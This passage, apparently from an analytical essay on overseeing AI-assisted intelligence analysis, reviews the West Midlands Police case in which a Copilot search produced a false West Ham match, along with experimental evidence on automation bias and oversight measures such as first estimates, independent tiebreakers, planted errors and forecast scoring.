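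The police also had reliable reasons to think the match was risky. In early September they received high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including calls for people in Birmingham to "arm themselves". Yet they gave the advisory group much more evidence about the danger from Maccabi's supporters than about the danger to them. The committee agreed with Cooke that confirmation bias had affected the assessment, and it could not rule out political pressure. Neither inquiry found that the fans would have been admitted if nobody had used Copilot.

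### Why nobody corrected it

Professional clubs' fixtures are public, so checking the West Ham match should have taken a few minutes. In the seven weeks between the search and the written report, the claim went from the intelligence manager to the silver commander, into the silver plan, through a gold meeting and into a document that the force's most senior officers approved.

The false claims about Amsterdam were harder to check, but they should also have been caught, because the police had read the official Dutch reports, which confirmed that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. The Home Affairs Committee also criticised the advisory group for accepting the police recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. When the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October, the police replied with the letter containing the false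 claims. The request gave officers a reason to strengthen their case, when the group needed someone to test it.

On 17 September, the day the manager briefed the false match to the gold meeting, an ethics panel asked about Copilot training, according to minutes found by The JC, a Jewish newspaper. An assistant chief constable replied that the force had written a policy on access and permitted uses, but warned that training every officer would be very expensive. The Home Affairs Committee later saw evidence that the search was unauthorised. The policy evidently did not prevent the search or bring it to light.

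The force also could not quickly say where the claim had come from. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that an officer had found it through Google and that the force did not use AI. Three days later he learned that Copilot had been used. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but it understood that others in the force knew about Copilot by his second appearance. Guildford retired in January. The JC reported that his acting successor suspended the use of Copilot and promised training.

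The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said in August that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It is also examining whether senior officers failed to check the report and presented the risks in an unbalanced way. The IOPC had reached no findings and stressed that its notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. It also said the 24 October briefing underpinned the ban, which can be true only of the group's second look at the question.

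### Where someone could have stopped the error

| Case | Where the error entered | Who could have caught it | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | Source reports that nobody had vetted, and a fixed assumption | Source handlers, analysts, agency leaders | The claims fitted the assumption, and doubts did not reach the people using them |
| Israel, 2023 | Beliefs about what Hamas wanted and could do | Intelligence officers and commanders | They explained away contrary signs and expected a clearer warning |
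| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew's reading and relaying of data | Anyone following the recorded altitude | Stress, minutes to decide, and an awkward display |
| Patriot, 2003 (Tornado) | The software's classification | The battery crew | About a minute to decide, no link to other units, and training to trust the system |
| West Midlands Police, 2025 | An AI search, and exaggeration by officers | The intelligence manager, commanders, the advisory group | The claims suited the case they were making, and nobody went back to the source |

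In every case except the Patriot shootdown, people already had information that should have made them doubt the conclusion: the rocket specifications, the Hamas plan, the altitude data and the Dutch reports. A tool that only found more material would not obviously have helped, because the difficulty was giving contrary evidence its proper weight. However, this evidence would have stood out less at the time than it does in hindsight.

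Lack of time explains much of what happened in the two air-defence cases but not in Birmingham, where each additional reader seems to have added little protection. If five people independently check a false claim and each has a 50% chance of spotting the error, it gets past all of them about 3% of the time. If only the first person checks it and the other four rely on that check, it gets through 50% of the time, with the same five approvals on record.

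The West Ham error also came to light because anyone with a fixture list could disprove it. An invented motive for a foreign president might never have been detected. Public cases of AI error in intelligence therefore probably overrepresent false names, dates and events, and miss many of the mistakes about intentions that all-source analysts have most reason to worry about.

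## Measures for overseeing AI-assisted analysis and how well each has been tested

Several people read and approved the police report that contained the invented West Ham match. Most proposals for overseeing AI still depend on a person noticing the tool's mistakes, and researchers have seldom measured how often people catch them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 review of 74 studies, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in this field. By its count, researchers had proposed oversight in five of nine areas of work and fully evaluated it in none.

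No published study appears to have tested the measures below on working all-source analysts who use AI. Most of the evidence comes from online volunteers, and some comes from doctors, tutors and soldiers.

### Recording an estimate first

The analyst writes down her own probabilities, main evidence and confidence before the system shows its answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) specifies such a procedure for accountants, where the software hides the model's output until the person records an estimate. Recording takes minutes, but the analyst must first read the important reports herself, which uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

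*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment. In it, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave good advice on the first two cases and bad advice on the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the advice, and the other half saw the advice first.

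| Correct answers on the case with bad advice | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when asked to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who made their own judgment first were much more accurate until they saw the system's bad advice. After that, their lead shrank to nine points, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 10 of these 74 people ended up with the system's answer, but another 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. An analyst who did the same would move from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" and give the minister a less informative assessment than her first one.

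Agudo and colleagues cite two experiments with more favourable results. In one, on pre-trial risk, people who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw it first or never saw it. In the other, on the carbohydrate content of meals, people resisted wrong advice better if they had answered before seeing it.

Committing to an answer could also make people less willing to change it when it is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants disagreed with an AI in 206 trials. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less often they adopted the AI's, even after the researchers adjusted for which of the two was right. This does not show that writing an answer down makes people less willing to change it, and the accounting protocol treats the question as open.

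Even if an analyst's first estimate does not improve the final one, an agency can use it to measure how often its analysts correct the tool and how often the tool corrects them. A milder version, showing the evidence before the AI's answer, has less support so far. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised checking health claims in one of three ways. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. Those who had practised with the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and may have done slightly worse.

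### Prompts that demand reasons

Software can also make analysts stop and justify their reasoning before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking why it might be wrong. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and the idea comes from medicine and aviation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that such prompts reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but users often found the most effective ones frustrating. An agency would therefore have to keep analysts from giving empty answers just to get past the prompts.

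The wording of reflective questions seems to matter. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), such questions led people to think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but people still tended to follow wrong suggestions. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. Most tests have involved single decisions, whereas an analyst may talk to a language model for an hour.

A dissertation on military cyber-intelligence reports the largest benefit. Its experiment, with 156 participants, compared a control condition with three aids: generating alternative scenarios, help with probabilities, and adversarial questioning, which challenges the person's reasoning. The tasks covered intercepted signals, images and public sources, at two levels of ambiguity. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control, and helped most when the evidence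 was ambiguous.

The gain equals 1.3 standard deviations, so the average person with adversarial questioning would have beaten about 90% of the control group. An effect that large from a short intervention needs replication, especially because each group would have had only 39 people if participants were split evenly. The dissertation's abstract does not identify the participants as analysts or give the share of AI suggestions that were correct. That share matters because a prompt that made people doubt every suggestion would appear very effective if most of the suggestions were wrong.

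A language model could generate the questions. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that checks the user's own argument for gaps, conflicts and unreliable support, and generates questions about what would follow if part of the argument were different. In the border case, one question might be whether an attack would still be unlikely if the source's friend were lying. The system needs a model trained for each kind of decision, which would be costly for an agency that covers hundreds of subjects.

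### Explanations from the model

Explanations may be a safeguard because an analyst can check a reason more easily than a bare label, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased people's acceptance of incorrect recommendations. In another set of five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

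Analysts can decide where to ask for explanations by considering whether checking one would take less work than answering the question themselves. If a model cites an intercept in which a colonel complains about leave, the analyst can open it in a minute. If its explanation is that the president is bluffing because leaders in his position usually do, checking that takes about as much work as answering the original question.

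Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutors and online volunteers who received AI suggestions about teaching decisions. On questions where the AI was wrong, its suggestions caused both groups to make more mistakes, whether it gave a label alone, written reasons or highlighted text. With labels alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and volunteers on 76%. With written reasons alone, the two groups did not differ significantly.

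*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and explanations reduced that aversion. The abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful but gives no measure of whether they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Without that measure, it is unclear whether greater acceptance of the recommendations improved their judgment.

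An aid could also withhold its recommendation and list the evidence for and against each hypothesis, much as an ACH matrix does. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found that this approach did not significantly improve decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence, which may explain the result.

### Showing how often the aid is right

An agency could display the tool's record on similar questions next to each answer. To do this, the agency would need a set of past cases with known outcomes, grouped narrowly enough that the record applies to the question at hand. For example, a classifier might correctly identify 95% of vehicles in open desert but only 60% under camouflage nets, and an average of the two would mislead an imagery analyst in both settings.

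In *Engaging with AI*, showing the system's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. But stated confidence can differ from measured accuracy, and a model can be confidently wrong about a planted report. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were told that a program predicted reoffending correctly 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their answers after seeing its prediction, but the accuracy figure may not be the reason, because they had also answered before seeing the prediction.

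Officials often use decision aids without knowing how often the warnings prove correct. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to assess inmates' risk of reoffending, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. About 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, but the software does not show staff this figure. Staff may mostly be agreeing with correct low-risk ratings, so the high rate of agreement does not prove that they trust the system too much. But someone who knew the 18% figure would probably treat a high-risk rating as a reason to look further into the case.

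Experiments with West Point cadets suggest that trained people respond to information about testing, even when that information is worthless. Any testing record on display therefore has to be accurate and current. For judgments about a foreign leader's intentions, an accurate display would usually read "no record".

### Marking AI contributions and keeping the prompts

A label shows the reader that AI contributed, while a log records the prompts, the model version, the output and the sources used. The log is more useful for finding mistakes. West Midlands Police took weeks to discover that Copilot had produced the West Ham match, and a stored prompt would have shown this in minutes. Logs cost little to store, but they put sensitive questions in one place, which makes them a target for foreign intelligence services.

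No experiment appears to show that either measure makes assessments more accurate. The 2026 review found no system that tracked the origin of its claims well enough for a court, and no study that saved copies of sources that might later change or vanish. Only one of the 74 studies measured hallucination in a complete open-source intelligence system. It found a hallucination rate of 4% and a citation accuracy of 96%, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. Even with that citation accuracy, an assessment with 50 citations would contain two inaccurate ones on average.

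McMahon says a tool should cite the original documents, mark their exact words as quotations, and state the basis for any description it adds, so that an analyst can keep facts apart from judgments. The analyst could then see, for example, that "drove evasively" was the tool's phrase and not the surveillance team's. McMahon doubts that analysts can always declare their use of AI, because machine learning may already have sorted the records they search without their knowledge.

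### Asking several models

A second model can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same one. If three models are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. Now suppose the models are just as accurate, but all three make the same mistake in 10% of cases, perhaps because they read the same planted report, and make their other mistakes independently. The majority is then right only about 89% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong about 12% of the time.

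More capable models have been found to make more similar errors, which suggests that different models' errors are not independent, though the finding came from models that are now old. An agency can easily measure the overlap by running its models on past questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. Averaging the models' forecasts is still sensible, and some of the best forecasting systems do it. But nobody appears to have tested whether showing analysts a second model's answer improves their judgment, and seeing three fluent drafts that agree could easily make them overconfident.

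### A second analyst who has not seen the output

People are less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as a model, at least when the people work separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement that uses this independence, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

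The researchers reconstructed this procedure from ten existing data sets rather than running it live. The data covered about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. In all ten sets, the procedure beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The average gain was 4.45 percentage points. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

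| | First person decides after seeing the advice | Second person decides without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person did better at confirming correct AI answers and worse at rejecting wrong ones. On these figures, the arrangement improves overall accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the ten datasets, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements.

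The same arrangement has limits when applied to the reliance model. If analysts are right 70% of the time, an aid is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, one analyst who responds to advice at the rates in the table would be right about 77% of the time. Adding a second analyst under this arrangement would raise accuracy to about 85%, almost exactly that of the aid alone. If the first analyst and the aid are instead both wrong in 12% of cases, accuracy with a second analyst falls to about 82%, because the second analyst never sees those shared mistakes. An agency worried about deception would also have to send a second analyst some cases where the first analyst and the aid agree.

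The main drawback of the tiebreaker arrangement is that it needs more people. Across the ten datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. Weak performers gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when the tiebreaker was a strong performer, so a manager might reserve senior analysts for this role. Even when ordinary AI advice came with explanations, the tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones.

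The people studied included dermatologists and other doctors but no intelligence analysts, and every question had two possible answers. In the border case, an agency would do better to average the separate probabilities than to ask a colleague to choose one of them.

### Planting items with known answers

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping drafts with known errors into their work. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of ordinary bags. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If they also find 30 real errors in the same batch, it probably contained about 50 real errors, of which they missed about 20. This estimate assumes that the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

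Small tests give only rough estimates of the catch rate. If 12 of 20 planted items are caught, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Narrowing that range to roughly 50–70% takes about 100 items. Someone has to write each item convincingly, and the agency must be certain that it can remove every one before a minister reads the paper.

The closest thing to a published test of this kind is an experiment described in the 2026 review. Ten professional threat hunters, who look for signs of hackers in computer networks, read genuine reports and fake ones written by a language model. They were as likely to judge a fake report true as a genuine one. In the 156-person dissertation's separate set of 50 simulated attacks, analysts alone detected 46% of the manipulation, the AI alone 39%, and the two together 71%. Neither result gives a general detection rate, but both suggest that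 an agency should not assume its reviewers catch most deliberate deception.

A planted test assesses oversight directly, which few of the other measures do. If the agency gives a new prompt or display to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, the test can also show whether the change helps.

### Scoring forecasts and reviewing outcomes

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice known faults, and scoring measures how accurate the final probabilities were. The forecasting tournaments showed that scoring is practical on a large scale, but they did not show how much scoring alone improves judgment.

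Scoring forecasts takes a modest but continuing amount of work. Analysts must give numerical probabilities for questions with a closing date, and someone must later decide what happened. If an analyst gives 50 events a 70% chance each, the share that happens could easily differ from 70% by 13 percentage points through luck alone, so one year's scores may not be enough to distinguish a good analyst from a fair one. Pooling the scores of everyone who used a tool makes it possible to evaluate the tool sooner.

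After-action review examines how analysts reached a particular judgment. Reviewing only failures would repeat the weakness of official inquiries. Reviewing a random sample of all assessments would avoid this, but no agency appears to have published the results of such a review.

### Pfaff's and McMahon's proposals

In her June 2026 essay for the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff made five recommendations to intelligence leaders.

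| Recommendation | How the evidence bears on it |
|---|---|
| Separate AI contributions from human ones, and describe the prompts | Useful for tracing errors, but no test shows that it improves accuracy |
| Require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques | Adversarial questioning looks promising, while most experiments on ACH found little benefit |
| Use several AI models together with human judgment | Works to the extent that their errors differ, which an agency should measure first |
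| Train analysts in AI's limits | General knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on how cadets and civilians handled wrong advice |
| Keep audit logs, validate, and hold after-action reviews when AI led to mistakes | Necessary for measuring anything, but the reviews should include successes |

The first recommendation conflicts with Pfaff's own view of generative AI as a co-author of the analyst's reasoning. If that view is right, an analyst could mark the paragraphs a model wrote but could not reliably tell which of her ideas came from it. A time-stamped first estimate would at least show what she thought before using the model.

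The evidence against general training is weak, and a better course might be more effective. The 2026 review cites a study of security professionals who rated their experience in the field at 4 out of 5 but their familiarity with language models at 2. Practice on planted errors, with feedback, would teach people where a specific tool fails, which a lecture about hallucinations may not do.

McMahon proposed in 2024 that ODNI amend the objectivity requirement in Directive 203 so that analysts who use generative AI must "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also called for a permanent working group to study AI's effect on the standards, and for a pre-mortem, in which one committee imagines how agencies will use a tool and another works out how that use could fail. ODNI has not adopted the amendment.

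His text makes it clear who answers for an assessment, but an analyst could comply with it and still be wrong about whether her judgment was independent. If she reads the model's draft first, she may sincerely believe that her conclusion is her own, but the Spanish experiment suggests that she would often have reached a different one alone. If the text also required her to record an estimate before reading the draft, a reviewer could check whether her judgment changed afterward.

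The amendment would also be limited to judgments and generative tools. McMahon chose this limit so that analysts would not have to account for every system that had processed their data. The limit keeps the rule workable, but the rule would not cover a search tool that hid every report about the trade talks.

### Should a person approve every judgment?

Many people in government and research think that a human should approve each judgment an AI system contributes to. The 2026 review comes close to this. It recommends that models help with collection and sorting while analysts stay responsible for verification, reporting and decision support, on the grounds that nobody has shown the systems to be reliable against an adversary. But the test with threat hunters weakens the case for relying on analysts' approval.

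Critics worry about how human approval works in practice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger lies in how people and machines interact, especially in automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that this bias has already harmed users and bystanders. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, describes an extreme case, citing reports that many Israeli operators approved suggestions from a targeting system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds each. The system had identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that AI speeds up target recommendations, which leaves reviewers with more to approve.

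The alternative is to assign people to tasks where they measurably add accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports one such case, in which reviewers checked whether court papers met the requirements for ruling against a defendant who had not responded. Working alone, the reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they did better than the AI alone on most. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its incorrect advice.

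A model's uncertainty can help an agency choose which cases to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76. Showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper interprets the difference as over-reliance, but people did not become less accurate on either set of questions, so the help seems to have been worthwhile. Selecting cases this way misses the mistakes a model makes with high confidence, so an agency would also need to check a random sample of the cases on which the model is confident.

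Targeted review is clearly the better policy for image labels, translations and other output that someone can later check, because an agency can test whether its reviewers help and move them to harder cases if they do not. No such test exists for judgments about matters such as a president's intentions, so an agency cannot use this policy to decide whether people should review them. Until a test exists, having people review these judgments by default is a reasonable precaution because a mistake could do great harm, but such review has not been proven to prevent mistakes.

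Some defenders of universal approval would keep it even if it lowered accuracy. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision. A minister deciding whether to send troops to the border needs someone who can be questioned, can admit and correct a mistake, and has a reason to take care, which an aid that is right 95% of the time does not provide.

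Accountability is a good reason to put a person's name on every assessment, but a weaker reason to have that person approve every label and search result that went into it. Someone who signs for 500 outputs without time to examine them is accountable only in that they can be blamed for errors. The named analyst could instead answer for the assessment as a whole and for how the team checked its parts, including the decision to leave some outputs unreviewed. This arrangement preserves accountability and lets the agency assign reviewers where they help, provided the analyst has the authority to refuse to sign.

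### One assessment from start to finish

The border question is important enough to justify most of the measures. The table shows where each would go.

| Step | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the question | The analyst and her manager define an attack and a closing date | Tournament questions needed both to be scorable |
| 2. Search | A tool ranks the reports. The analyst reads the main ones in full, plus a random sample of those it ranked low | People with aids miss what the aid does not flag, but nobody has tested this remedy |
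| 3. First estimate | She records her probabilities before the software shows the AI's | Agudo and colleagues found better first judgments, but little lasting protection |
| 4. AI estimate | The tool gives its probabilities, its sources and its record on similar questions, if it has one | Displayed confidence helped volunteers in *Engaging with AI* |
| 5. Challenge | She writes down the best reason the AI could be wrong, and the best reason she could be | The 156-person experiment, which needs replication |
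| 6. Separate view | A senior colleague reads the main reports and gives an estimate without seeing the other two | Berger and colleagues, with data from doctors and volunteers |
| 7. Draft and sign | The software stores the prompts and sources, and the analyst signs | Accountability and tracing errors, with no test of accuracy |
| 8. Score | The agency records the outcome and scores all the estimates | Tournaments show it is practical, but did not isolate its effect |

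Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20%, the AI at 45% and a colleague at 25%. Before averaging the three estimates, the analyst checks why the AI's is so much higher. Its sources include three reports that the high command has cancelled all leave, but all three come from the same intercepted call. She has the tool count them once, and its estimate falls to 30%. The average is now 25%, so she writes "unlikely". The log also keeps the original 45% so the agency can track how often the tool makes this mistake.

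The colleague's estimate is independent of the AI's, but it still depends on the reporting. If the neighbouring state planted the story about a trade concession, all three estimates may be too low, and the steps in the table might not reveal this. The analyst therefore states in the paper how much the judgment depends on that source and what the estimate would be without it.

Routine work would need much less oversight. For a batch of vehicle labels, the agency might skip the written challenge, send only uncertain labels and a random sample to an interpreter, and use planted images to check how many errors the interpreter catches. The agency would keep planted errors out of the border paper and test the colleague on separate practice drafts.

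On the sixty-first day, someone who did not write the paper records whether the army crossed the border. The published estimate of 25% earns a Brier score of about 0.56 if it did and about 0.06 if it did not. The agency pools this score with those of all other assessments made with the tool, and scores the analyst's first estimate, the AI's and the colleague's in the same way. After a few hundred such questions, the agency could see which of these three estimates to give more weight.
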